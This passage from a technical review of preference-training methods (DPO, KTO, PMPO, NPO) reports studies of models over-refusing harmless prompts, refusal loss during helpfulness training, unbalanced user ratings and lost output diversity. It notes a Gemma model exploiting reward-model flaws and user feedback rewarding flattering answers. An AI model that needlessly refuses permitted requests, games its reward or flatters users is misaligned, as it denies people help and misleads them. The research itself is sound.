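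When Stephan and colleagues tried a stricter limit, making the model match the original model's full next-token probabilities at every position on out-of-scope prompts, adherence on in-scope prompts dropped substantially. The results also depend heavily on GPT-4, which decided where most instructions applied and graded most of the answers.

### How researchers measure needless refusal

Refusal is the best-studied case, because an assistant that refuses harmful requests has to recognise harmless ones that look similar. Researchers call the refusal of harmless requests over-refusal. XSTest, a common test, contains unsafe prompts and safe prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python program. OR-Bench contains toxic prompts and difficult but acceptable ones. Both tests therefore measure how often a model refuses harmless prompts and how often it refuses harmful ones.

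A model that refuses everything gets the best possible safety score if the score uses only harmful prompts, as the one for B-DPO does. *DOG-DPO* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) includes an example. It compares ways to choose 30,000 safety pairs from a pool of 259,000 by running DPO on Llama-3.1-8B with each selection. One method, SDPO, first trains a reference model with DPO and uses it to filter out unstable examples. The model trained on SDPO's selection had attack success rates of zero on three sets of harmful prompts, the best scores in the comparison, but it refused 39% of the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak. The paper reports that the selection methods that need less computation did not cause this problem. Its own method let through 3.5% of WildJailbreak's attacks, so a ranking by attack success alone would have put SDPO ahead.

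Refusals are difficult to measure. Some researchers search for phrases such as "I cannot" near the start of an answer, while others ask a second language model to decide whether the answer is a refusal. A response that isn't a refusal may still be harmless. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026), an audit of Arabic models, examined 44 responses that did not effectively refuse harmful prompts. Of these, 25 were harmful, 9 mixed a refusal with harmful content, 6 were confused or irrelevant, and 4 steered the user towards something safe.

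### Training that produces too much refusal

Zbib and colleagues also showed how quickly one-sided training can make a model refuse everything. They trained five Arabic-capable models to imitate refusals of harmful prompts, with no harmless prompts in the data, and tested them on 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful prompts written by people. They used SFT, not DPO, but the data were one-sided in the same way as in the two-number model.

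After 10 training steps of 32 examples each, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model refused every harmful prompt and every harmless one. ALLaM, an Arabic-centred model, refused all the harmful prompts and 99.9% of the harmless ones. Two Qwen2.5 models took longer, but both refused more than 80% of harmless prompts by step 30. The refusal rate on harmful prompts alone would have shown steady improvement up to 100%.

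Adding harmless prompts with helpful answers prevented the collapse. Models trained on the best mixtures refused 90% to 93% of harmful prompts and 14% to 23% of harmless ones. For ALLaM, this was a large gain over any point in the refusal-only run. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model refused 92.4% of harmful prompts and 18.6% of harmless ones with its best mixture, almost the same as the 92.0% and 18.4% it reached after 10 steps of refusal-only training. For Qwen, the harmless examples mainly removed the need to stop training at exactly the right moment.

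Training on equal numbers of harmful and general prompts can still make a model refuse more harmless requests while barely improving its safety. Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on a dataset built from 5,000 prompts of each kind. With ordinary safe responses as targets, the share of safe answers to harmful prompts rose only from 76.0% to 79.6% on one test and from 31.0% to 33.5% on another, while the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused rose from 1.2% to 12.4%. When the targets also contained reasoning about safety policies, the shares of safe answers rose to 96.0% and 86.0%, and the model refused only 8.2% of the harmless prompts. The content of the target responses can thus matter more than the number of prompts of each kind. One likely reason is that reasoning about a policy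 gives the model a basis for refusing one request and answering a similar one.

Zbib and colleagues varied the share of harmless examples from 70% to 95%. For ALLaM, going from the lowest share to the highest cut needless refusals from 28.1% to 17.7%, while refusals of harmful prompts fell only from 94.7% to 92.4%. Fanar, another Arabic-centred model, had a larger drop in refusals of harmful prompts, from 88.2% at 75% harmless examples to 79.0% at 95%, while its needless refusals fell from 14.9% to 8.6%. Both Qwen models and Llama still refused at least twice as many harmless prompts as before training, even when refusals made up only 5% of the data.

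These figures don't isolate the effect of the ratio. Zbib and colleagues acknowledge that they tried six mixtures on one model and only three on others, and did not equalise the amount of training. They also did not keep the exact number of examples for each mixture, so a run with fewer refusals might differ in the number of examples as well as their proportions. They varied the ratio only in SFT. Their DPO data always had 10,000 pairs each for harmful and harmless prompts, so the best ratio for DPO remains unknown.

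### Refusals lost to helpfulness training

General helpfulness data can produce the opposite failure. If the pairs reward good answers to ordinary requests and none shows when to decline, nothing in the data preserves a model's earlier tendency to refuse. Razin and colleagues found that even training a model to refuse can weaken this tendency when the two responses in a pair are too similar.

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) measured the loss of refusals in an OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters. They gave copies of the partly trained model different text for the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. Every copy then received the same SFT, which included examples of refusal, and the same DPO on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. After SFT, the copy last trained on web text and the one last trained on text about safety refused harmful requests about equally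 often. The table shows how many percentage points each one's refusal rate fell during DPO, averaged over three runs.

| Harmful prompts | Web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts only | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 |

Both copies lost much of their tendency to refuse, and the drop was largest on XSTest, where unsafe prompts closely resemble safe ones. A lower learning rate made the drop smaller. The safety text kept its advantage when human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models, replaced UltraFeedback.

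Lu and colleagues found a similar loss of refusal without preference pairs. They took the same two copies after SFT and used reinforcement learning to teach them to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web-text copy and 6.1 points in the safety-text copy. A model can't learn from rewards for correct arithmetic that answering is better than refusing, so at least some of the loss must come from further training that doesn't maintain refusal. The preference labels might add to it, because a model trained on pairs where the helpful answer wins might learn always to answer. Lu and colleagues don't report how many of the UltraFeedback pairs include a refusal, which would help to show whether the labels did so.

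The safety text is a limited remedy. The copy trained on it last also refused more of the acceptable prompts in OR-Bench, so it had kept a general tendency to refuse rather than a better ability to recognise harm. Most of the protection disappeared when ordinary web text followed the safety text. The benefit also shrank with longer pretraining, from 9.1 points for a model pretrained on 49 billion tokens to about 0.5 for one pretrained on 4 trillion, which is closer to the training of a released model.

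A more direct remedy might be to adapt C3PO's method of preserving the model's original answers to prompts outside an instruction's scope. During helpfulness training, a developer could add harmful prompts with the SFT model's own refusals as targets. Lu and colleagues did not test this, and the Arabic results suggest that the developer would also need to add harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones, to keep the model from refusing too often.

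### Pairs in both directions

The DPO experiments of Zbib and colleagues come closest to testing whether the preference data needs refusals as rejected answers to harmless prompts. They started from the best SFT version of each model and used β = 0.1. For harmful prompts, every pair ranked a refusal above a harmful answer. For harmless prompts, one version of the data compared two helpful answers, and the other ranked a helpful answer above a needless refusal. Each cell below gives the percentages of harmless and harmful prompts refused, in that order.

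| Model | Before SFT | After SFT | DPO with two helpful answers | DPO with a helpful answer above a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 19.4 / 86.2 | 16.5 / 92.3 | 17.3 / 88.0 | 16.3 / 88.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.6 / 79.6 | 22.0 / 92.8 | 28.3 / 94.5 | 31.3 / 96.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.5 / 71.1 | 22.6 / 92.8 | 17.8 / 85.7 | 17.9 / 86.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.3 / 69.9 | 18.6 / 92.4 | 14.7 / 90.3 | 13.8 / 89.4 |
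| Fanar 9B | 28.8 / 74.7 | 14.0 / 90.0 | 30.1 / 97.2 | not measured directly |

The two versions differed by at most 3 points on either measure. The largest difference was on Llama, where the pairs meant to discourage needless refusal led to more needless refusal. The two-number model's prediction therefore failed in this test.

DPO also didn't reliably help the models tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. It mostly changed how willing they were to refuse in general. The two Qwen models refused fewer prompts of both kinds, while Llama refused more of both, as did Fanar with the only version measured. The gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts roughly measures how well a model distinguishes them. With the pairs against needless refusal, this gap narrowed for three of the four models and widened by about 2 points for the larger Qwen model.

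The choice of harmless prompts may explain this. They came from a general collection of Arabic preference data, while the harmful ones came from a translation of BeaverTails. A model could satisfy both sets of pairs by learning to tell the two sources apart. It would then have little guidance on sensitive but acceptable questions about medicine, law or the news, which share words with harmful requests. In *RLVF*'s terms, the data had out-of-scope prompts but perhaps few near-scope ones. Zbib and colleagues did not test harmless prompts chosen to resemble harmful ones, so this is a guess.

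The pairs against needless refusal may still have made training more predictable. The researchers repeated each DPO run with the training file in three different orders. When the pairs contained two helpful answers, Llama's needless refusal rates were 28.3%, 29.5% and 74.8%. When the pairs ranked a helpful answer above a refusal, all three rates were between 31.3% and 31.4%. ALLaM showed the same pattern on a smaller scale, with rates that varied by 5 points for the first kind of pair and half a point for the second. Both Qwen models were stable with either kind. The training software reshuffled the files, so their order may not have caused the 74.8% result. That result came from a single run, and more repetitions would be needed to confirm that one kind of pair is safer.

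The measurements are also less exact than they appear in the table. On one balanced sample, the automatic judge found that models refused 16.7% of harmless prompts and 82.0% of harmful ones, while human reviewers found 23.3% and 76.7%. These gaps of 5 to 7 points are larger than most of the differences between the two versions, though some of the error should cancel when the same judge rates both.

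Refusals also depended on how the prompt was written. In a separate test, before any training, ALLaM refused 10.8% of harmless prompts in standard Arabic but 45.0% of the same prompts in Arabizi (Arabic written in Latin letters). SFT lowered ALLaM's Arabizi rate only to 43.3% and raised Llama's from 49.6% to 57.1%. All the harmful training prompts were in standard Arabic. The judge was least accurate on Arabizi, at 77.5%, so the Arabizi figures are less reliable than the others.

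### Fewer false refusals without harmless pairs

A study of Hausa, a West African language, appears to show that DPO can correct over-refusal without any harmless prompts. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) machine-translated 10,000 prompts and their responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, an English safety dataset, and had people correct 3,000 of the translations. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with SFT and then DPO, on either the 3,000 corrected translations or all 10,000, and used Google's Gemini to judge the answers.

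| Training | Harmless prompts refused | Language quality on harmful prompts (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 0.02 |
| SFT on the corrected part | 40.5% | 0.24 |
| The same, then DPO | 11.0% | 0.02 |
| SFT on everything | 24.5% | 0.35 |
| The same, then DPO | 11.0% | 0.04 |

The rise to 40.5% after SFT is expected from data about harmful requests alone. The fall to 11.0% after DPO is harder to explain. Lemofouet and colleagues believe that DPO's contrast between refusals and harmful answers taught the model when to refuse. But all the training prompts they describe come from categories of harm, and the 200 harmless prompts were used only for testing, so the training pairs could not show the model which requests to answer.

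More likely, DPO undid much of the SFT. After DPO, both false refusals and language quality were close to the untrained model's. In the sample answers to a question about a Hausa food, the untrained model and both DPO models replied mostly in Chinese, while the SFT models replied in Hausa. Likelihood displacement could have caused this by lowering the probability of the Hausa refusals that SFT had taught. The study doesn't report those probabilities, so the cause is uncertain.

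The reported safety score could not have revealed such a reversal, because every version of the model, including the untrained one, scored 100%. The judge counted any response without harmful content as a refusal. Asked how to steal candles from a shop, one DPO model invented a history of the brand instead of refusing or helping, and the judge counted this as a success. A model can therefore score 100% if its Hausa is too poor to convey anything harmful.

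The figures for harmless prompts are also inconsistent. The judge rated each answer as helpful, partly helpful or refused, and the helpfulness rate gives half credit for partly helpful answers. A model that refused only 11.0% of the prompts would therefore have a helpfulness rate of at least 44.5%, but the study reports 25.5% for one DPO model and 23.5% for the other. At least one of the two measures must be wrong or calculated differently from how the study describes, so the drop in refusals from 40.5% to 11.0% is weak evidence that DPO corrects over-refusal.

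## Approvals and disapprovals in unequal numbers

Most of the data described so far are comparisons, but a deployed product mainly collects unpaired feedback. Its users see one answer and may press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. As Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues argue in *KTO* (2024), such ratings are more plentiful than comparisons, and cheaper and faster to collect. Approvals and disapprovals need not arrive in equal numbers.

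DPO cannot learn from a rating of a single response, because the constant $Z(x)$ cancels only when two responses to the same prompt are compared. A developer could pair approved and disapproved answers to the same prompt, but this would leave most ratings unused because two users rarely type the same prompt.

### How KTO learns from single responses

KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people judge an outcome against a reference point, and that losses affect them more than gains of the same size. In DPO, the rejected response acts as the reference point for the chosen one. KTO uses the average implicit reward of the responses that the model currently writes:

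$$z = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\hat r(x,y')\big] = \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

A value function then scores each rated response by its distance from that point:

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y) - z\big) & \text{if users approved of } y \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(z - \hat r(x,y)\big) & \text{if they disapproved} \end{cases} \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big]$$

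The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ apply to desirable and undesirable examples, and $\lambda_y$ stands for whichever one matches the example. To lower the loss, the model has to move approved responses above the reference point and disapproved ones below it. If training makes an approved response more likely in a way that also shifts much of the model's other output, the KL divergence rises, $z$ rises with it, and the loss falls little.

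Computing $z$ exactly would mean sampling from the model at every step, which is slow. KTO instead matches each response in a batch with a different example's prompt, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model without the reference point $z$, accuracy fell by 4.0 points on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, and by 3.6 points on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

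KTO largely ignores examples that strongly contradict the model, but DPO gives them nearly full weight. KTO weights each example's gradient by $\lambda_y\,\sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u)$, where $u = \hat r(x,y) - z$. This weight is $\lambda_y/4$ at the start of training and shrinks as $u$ moves away from zero in either direction. An approved response 4 points below the reference point gets a weight of only $0.018\lambda_D$, whereas DPO gives a pair with a margin of −4 a weight of 0.98. Ignoring such examples helps if their labels are wrong, but Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that KTO may also skip difficult examples that the model needs to learn from.

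### Setting the weights from the counts

If both weights are 1 and disapprovals outnumber approvals ten to one, disapprovals begin with ten times the total influence. Let $n_D$ and $n_U$ be the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. The current version of the KTO paper recommends choosing the weights so that

$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \le \frac{3}{2}$$

If there are 1,000 approvals and 10,000 disapprovals, and $\lambda_U = 1$, the rule puts $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15. The approvals then have a total weight of 10,000 to 15,000, compared with 10,000 for the disapprovals. If the counts are reversed and $\lambda_D = 1$, $\lambda_U$ is between about 6.7 and 10.

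The weights also set the approval rate above which training favours a response. If a share $p$ of the ratings on a response are approvals, its average value is $p\lambda_D\,\sigma(u) + (1-p)\lambda_U\,\sigma(-u)$. This is linear in $\sigma(u)$, so training keeps pushing the response up if $p\lambda_D$ exceeds $(1-p)\lambda_U$ and keeps pushing it down otherwise. The threshold is 50% approval with equal weights, 9.1% with $\lambda_D = 10$ (the average approval rate in this dataset), and 6.3% with $\lambda_D = 15$. KTO has no intermediate target, unlike DPO, whose implicit rewards settle at a margin that reproduces the votes.

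Ethayarajh and colleagues found the recommended range by experiment, and they expect weighting in the opposite direction to work better where avoiding bad output matters most, as in preventing toxic text. Their results show that the range is only a rough guide. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, counting every chosen response as an approval and every rejected one as a disapproval. This made the two counts equal, and they kept $\lambda_U$ at 1 throughout.

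| $\lambda_D$ | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| 0.75 | 52.0 | 50.6 |
| 1 | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| 1.33 | 52.0 | 45.4 |
| 2 | 43.0 | 45.3 |
| DPO, for comparison | 40.0 | 44.1 |

Equal influence worked best on both tests. A $\lambda_D$ of 1.33, well inside the recommended range, cost 7 points on BBH.

### What happens when approvals go missing

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO on unbalanced data by training Llama-7B after randomly discarding a growing share of the desirable examples. At the extreme they dropped 90%, which left one approval for every ten disapprovals, and set $\lambda_D$ to 13.33. The KTO model still matched or beat a DPO model trained on all the pairs, as judged by GPT-4.

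Another test, on Mistral-7B, used only one response per prompt, so the data contained no pairs. This removed 72% of the data. With the remaining data, KTO's answers beat the reference answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 65.2% for KTO on all the data and 60.0% for DPO. The margins of error are close to 4 points, so the three results are hard to tell apart.

In *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) found that imbalance did much more harm. They adapted KTO to LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model, which starts from a fully masked answer and fills in the words over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. They trained it on a public set of about 13,500 labelled responses. With all the data, the trained model's answers beat the original model's in 65.9% of comparisons. They then removed some of either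 the desirable or the undesirable examples, and set the weights so that both classes kept equal total influence. Losing desirable examples reduced the win rate much more than losing undesirable ones.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. Jindal and colleagues measured how much of the improvement over the original model survived. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested whether KTO still matched DPO, which was an undemanding test at this model size. They report that preference training gave virtually no gain over SFT in models of up to 7 billion parameters, and that without a preceding SFT stage, KTO on the full data was significantly better than DPO for Llama-7B. A model could therefore lose much of KTO's benefit and still match DPO.

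The amount of data may explain more. If half of the labels in the diffusion study were approvals, as in its test set, a tenth of the approvals would be fewer than 700 examples. The Llama models trained on a mixture that included Anthropic's 170,000 dialogues, so a tenth of their approvals could still be many thousands. Giving the remaining approvals a larger weight restores their total influence but can't replace the variety of the lost examples.

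The diffusion study used a weight ratio of 1 and the Llama test about 1.33, a difference too small to be a convincing explanation. How the weights interact with the training batches could matter more. The diffusion study used batches of 8, so with one approval for every ten disapprovals, almost half of the batches would contain no approvals. With the KTO paper's batches of 32, about 5% would contain none.

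Jindal and colleagues also replaced KTO's reference point with the average reward of the batch, which the more common class dominates. Suppose approved responses have an implicit reward of 1 and disapproved ones −1, again with one approval for every ten disapprovals. The batch average is then about −0.82, and each approval's push, before multiplication by $\lambda_D$, is only half as strong as each disapproval's. With a reference point of zero, the two would be equally strong.

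The type of model may also contribute. Calculating a diffusion model's exact probability for a whole answer takes too much computation, so the method estimates it from a few randomly masked copies of the answer. A large weight on a rare approval also magnifies the error in that estimate.

These effects would weaken whichever class is rare, so they don't explain why losing approvals did more harm than losing disapprovals. A more likely reason is that an approval identifies a good answer, while a disapproval rules out only one of many bad ones. To separate the effects of the model, data and weighting, a researcher would have to change one of them while holding the number of approvals fixed.

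### Learning from one kind of feedback

Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, developed a method that works even when the data contain only approvals or only disapprovals. Its ideal target is the reference model's responses, restricted to those that people would approve of. If only approvals are available, training the model to match this target means making the approved responses as probable as possible, which is SFT, so the model learns by imitation.

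Disapprovals alone are harder to use. A loss that only lowers the probability of bad responses has no minimum, because a log-probability can fall without limit. The loss also doesn't determine which responses gain the probability that the bad ones lose. Likelihood displacement has the same cause, but disapprovals alone also provide no chosen response whose probability the loss could raise.

The solution is to write the target in a different way, as everything the reference model would write minus what people disapprove of. Imitating everything the reference model would write is equivalent to keeping a KL divergence small, so a KL term appears in the objective by derivation. The method, PMPO, combines both kinds of feedback:

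$$\max_\theta\; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mathcal{D}_a}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] - (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mathcal{D}_r}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_a$ holds the accepted responses, $\mathcal{D}_r$ holds the rejected ones, and α sets the balance between them. Each expectation is an average over its own set, so 1,000 approvals and 10,000 disapprovals have equal influence at α = 0.5 without further weighting. In this formula, β is the strength of the KL term. Like the term that Fisch and colleagues added to DPO, this KL term runs in the opposite direction from the penalty in RLHF.

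A small example shows what β does when α is 0. The reference model gives a disapproved response a probability of 50% and two acceptable ones 30% and 20%. If the model can set each probability freely, the best probability for each acceptable response is proportional to β times its reference probability. For the disapproved response, 1 is subtracted from that product.

| β | Disapproved | First acceptable | Second acceptable |
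|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| 4 | 33% | 40% | 27% |

At β = 2 the disapproved response disappears and the others keep their ratio of 3 to 2. A higher β only reduces its probability. Below 2 the objective has no maximum, because making the disapproved response less likely always increases it. This critical value is 1 divided by the share of the reference model's output that people disapprove of, so it would be 10 if that share were 10%. Abdolmaleki and colleagues simplify by using one β for all prompts. Their derivation also assumes that the rated responses come from the reference model, which would not be true of complaints about an older version of a product.

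The experimental results are consistent with the theory on the need for the KL term. In simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid figure run, training on disapprovals alone could collapse without the KL term and needed a β above 1 to work well. Changing β had little effect when training on approvals alone. For disapprovals alone, the researchers normally used β = 2. This matches the calculation above because they labelled the worse half of the samples as disapproved.

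In a robot-stacking task, 40,000 of the 140,000 recorded episodes were labelled, with each action in them given a single label, good or bad. Training the policy to imitate all 140,000 episodes replaced the KL term.

| Training signal | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitation of all episodes | 24 |
| Approvals only | 27 |
| Imitation and approvals | 26 |
| Imitation and disapprovals | 77 |
| All three | 93 |

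Disapprovals helped far more than approvals here, the reverse of the result in the diffusion study. The episodes already contained enough good behaviour, and the robot mainly had to learn which parts not to copy. Abdolmaleki and colleagues say they built the dataset to make this effect strong, and that it may be weaker in more natural settings.

They also trained Gemma 2B, a small language model, on 500,000 prompts. A reward model ranked four answers to each prompt, and the top two counted as approved. Training on approvals alone or disapprovals alone raised the reward. Using both raised it faster and was competitive with DPO, but also exploited flaws in the reward model soonest. Partway through training, the reward stayed high while the quality of the answers, as judged by GPT-4, fell. This setting is easier than learning from a fixed file of complaints, because the model kept generating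 new answers to be rated.

### Negative preference optimisation

Researchers on machine unlearning have a practical reason to train on negative examples alone. They want a model to forget particular training data, such as private or copyrighted text, and often have no better answer to put in its place. The traditional method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse on the unwanted text. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, showed that it soon wrecks the whole model, which starts to produce gibberish. Their alternative, NPO, is the DPO loss with the chosen response left out:

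$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(-\hat r(x,y)\big)\big]$$

Gradient ascent gives every example a constant weight of 1, however unlikely the response has become. Under NPO the weight is $2\sigma(\hat r)$, which starts at 1 and shrinks as the response becomes less likely. At β = 0.1, the weight is 0.57 when the response is ten thousand times less likely than at the start, and it falls to 0.02 only when the response is $10^{20}$ times less likely. A smaller β makes the weight fall more slowly, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

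Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier, the distance from the starting model grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO. NPO therefore slows the drift from the starting model, whereas PMPO's KL term pulls the model back towards it.

NPO was tested on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model must forget some of 200 invented authors. When Llama-2-7B-chat had to forget 10% of them, only NPO with a retain loss (SFT on the data to be kept) succeeded while largely preserving the model's other abilities. KTO with the same retain loss did not. The retain loss also improved forgetting, up to a point, so NPO's best results depend on positive examples too.

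Success in unlearning also differs from success in training an assistant. On the forgotten authors, the best models wrote fluent sentences with wrong facts, as a model that never saw the data would. A user who disapproved of a wrong answer would gain nothing from a different wrong answer. Even for unlearning, *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that negative feedback alone can destroy a model's ability to write coherently about the forgotten material. Its method adds plausible alternative answers as chosen responses. *UPCORE* (2025) found NPO more stable than gradient ascent but very slow to train.

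*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025), however, reports that penalising only wrong answers to reasoning problems shifts probability towards other plausible steps that the model already favours. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that it is more efficient to specify what a model should avoid than what it should do, because errors can be listed while good answers depend on context.

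The argument works only if most of what remains after removing the errors is good. That is plausible for a capable model on a problem it can nearly solve, but less so for a weak model or an unfamiliar task. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two small Llama models with NPO and found that steps throughout training moved the models towards the answers they would eventually give. Probability therefore moved in a steady direction, but the final model's own answers defined that direction, so the test can't show whether those answers were good.

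### Who bothers to rate

All these methods use the ratings as recorded, but most users never rate a response. Suppose dissatisfied users are ten times as likely to rate as satisfied ones, whatever the response. The recorded odds of approval are then a tenth of the true odds for every response, and setting $\lambda_D$ to ten times $\lambda_U$ corrects the error exactly.

However, this factor cannot be calculated from the counts. If every user rates, 1,000 approvals and 10,000 disapprovals mean that 9% were satisfied. If dissatisfied users are ten times as likely to rate, the same counts mean that half were satisfied. KTO's rule gives the same weights in both cases.

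No choice of the two weights can help when the willingness to rate depends on the kind of answer. Suppose that flattery makes satisfied users more inclined to press the button, and that a product gives 10,000 answers of each kind:

| | Plain answers | Flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 9,000 | 7,000 |
| Satisfied users who rate | 1% | 5% |
| Dissatisfied users who rate | 10% | 10% |
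| Approvals / disapprovals | 90 / 100 | 350 / 300 |
| Approval share of the ratings | 47% | 54% |

Plain answers satisfy more people but get worse ratings. The weights multiply the odds of approval by the same factor for both kinds of answer, so the flattering answers stay ahead at any setting. With $\lambda_D$ at 0.91, the lower end of KTO's recommended range for this example, training would promote the flattering answers and suppress the plain ones. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI said after its GPT-4o update that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses.

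The imbalance experiments do not test for this problem, because Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded approvals at random and the remaining ones still represented the full set. In a real product, the missing approvals are those of people who had no urge to respond. The researchers do warn that preference data come from groups unrepresentative of the population, and that KTO with equal weights resolves contradictions in favour of the majority. When ratings come from volunteers, this means the majority of those who chose to rate.

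A developer could measure the distortion by asking a random sample of users to rate an answer and comparing their ratings with the voluntary ones for each kind of answer. With enough responses, the developer could correct each kind separately, though users who declined to rate would still be missing.

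## Loss of variety in the model's answers

Output diversity is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ. Preference training can reduce it even when each answer is good. When Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO model for a hundred two-sentence stories about a doctor, it often gave the doctor the same name. DPO amplifies small leads in the votes, which would explain this.

Low diversity does no harm on a question with one right answer, as long as the model is right. It matters more for fiction, contested questions, and hard problems where a user wants several different attempts.

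### Measuring variety

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers to each prompt and compared them in several ways. The simplest measure concerns wording. It counts the distinct sequences of $n$ tokens across the answers and divides by the number that random drawing would produce:

$$\text{EAD}_n = \frac{U}{V\Big(1 - \big(\tfrac{V-1}{V}\big)^T\Big)}$$

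Here $U$ is the number of distinct sequences, $T$ the total number of sequences and $V$ the size of the model's vocabulary. The denominator corrects for length, because longer answers contain more distinct sequences by chance. The final score, EAD, is the average over sequence lengths of one to five tokens.

Semantic distance compares meanings instead. A separate model turns each answer into a vector, and the score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of vectors. It is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing and close to 1 if they are unrelated.

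The Vendi Score uses the same vectors to estimate the effective number of different answers:

$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between answers, divided by the number of answers. The next table applies both measures to some invented sets of 16 answers.

| Sixteen answers | Semantic distance | Effective number |
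|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 1 |
| All slightly different (0.05 apart) | 0.05 | 1.37 |
| 15 identical, 1 unrelated | 0.125 | 1.26 |
| 8 of one kind, 8 of an unrelated kind | 0.53 | 2 |
| All unrelated | 1 | 16 |

These two measures can disagree even though they use the same vectors. A single unrelated answer raises the average distance more than slight differences among all the answers do, but it raises the effective number less.

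Fine-tuning can make a model's answers more varied in wording but more alike in meaning. On a set of story prompts, EAD rose from 0.23 for the base model (the model before any fine-tuning) to 0.80 for one of its fine-tuned versions, while semantic distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Some of the rise in EAD may come from less repetition within each story, since such repetition also lowers EAD.

A fourth measure is whether the answers contradict one another. On prompts about contested values, the semantic distance between the same fine-tuned model's answers was 78% lower than the base model's, but the answers still contradicted one another slightly more than they agreed. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model was expressing several viewpoints or was merely inconsistent.

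### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to trace where its answers lost variety. They used 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions.

The versions belong to three lines. In the Think line, SFT used about 2.3 million examples of step-by-step reasoning written by two teacher models. The Instruct line started from the Think model after SFT and had a second round of SFT on about 2.2 million examples, which came from a wider range of sources and didn't include the reasoning. Both lines then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero line applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The table gives the change in semantic distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

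| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

DPO therefore removed far more variety in the Instruct line than in the Think line. It also removed a larger share of the variety that remained after SFT, about 37% in the Instruct line and about 11% in the Think line. Karouzos and colleagues argue that SFT had left little for DPO to remove in the Think line, but the difference in shares means this can't be the whole explanation.

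They also suggest that once SFT has narrowed a model, both responses in a preference pair resemble its usual answer, so training on the pair changes the model little. This is doubtful, because other models wrote both responses in the Think line's delta-learning pairs.

The effect of DPO also varied by task. On XSum, a set of news articles to summarise, it reduced the Instruct model's semantic distance from 0.282 to 0.083. Its summaries also became better, winning 94% of comparisons with reference summaries, up from 52%. On GSM8K's arithmetic problems, DPO increased the distance from 0.105 to 0.141.

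We can't tell from this design what caused the difference between the lines. The Instruct line started from a model that had already lost most of its variety, so its figure for SFT combines that loss with a partial recovery. The Instruct line also added longer conversations and pairs judged by GPT models to its DPO data. No run changed only the data, and none varied β. The study didn't measure vote shares or one-sided attributes in the pairs, so we can't attribute the 23% to any particular imbalance. Karouzos and colleagues recommend SFT data from more than two teachers, which is a reasonable inference from the comparison but untested.

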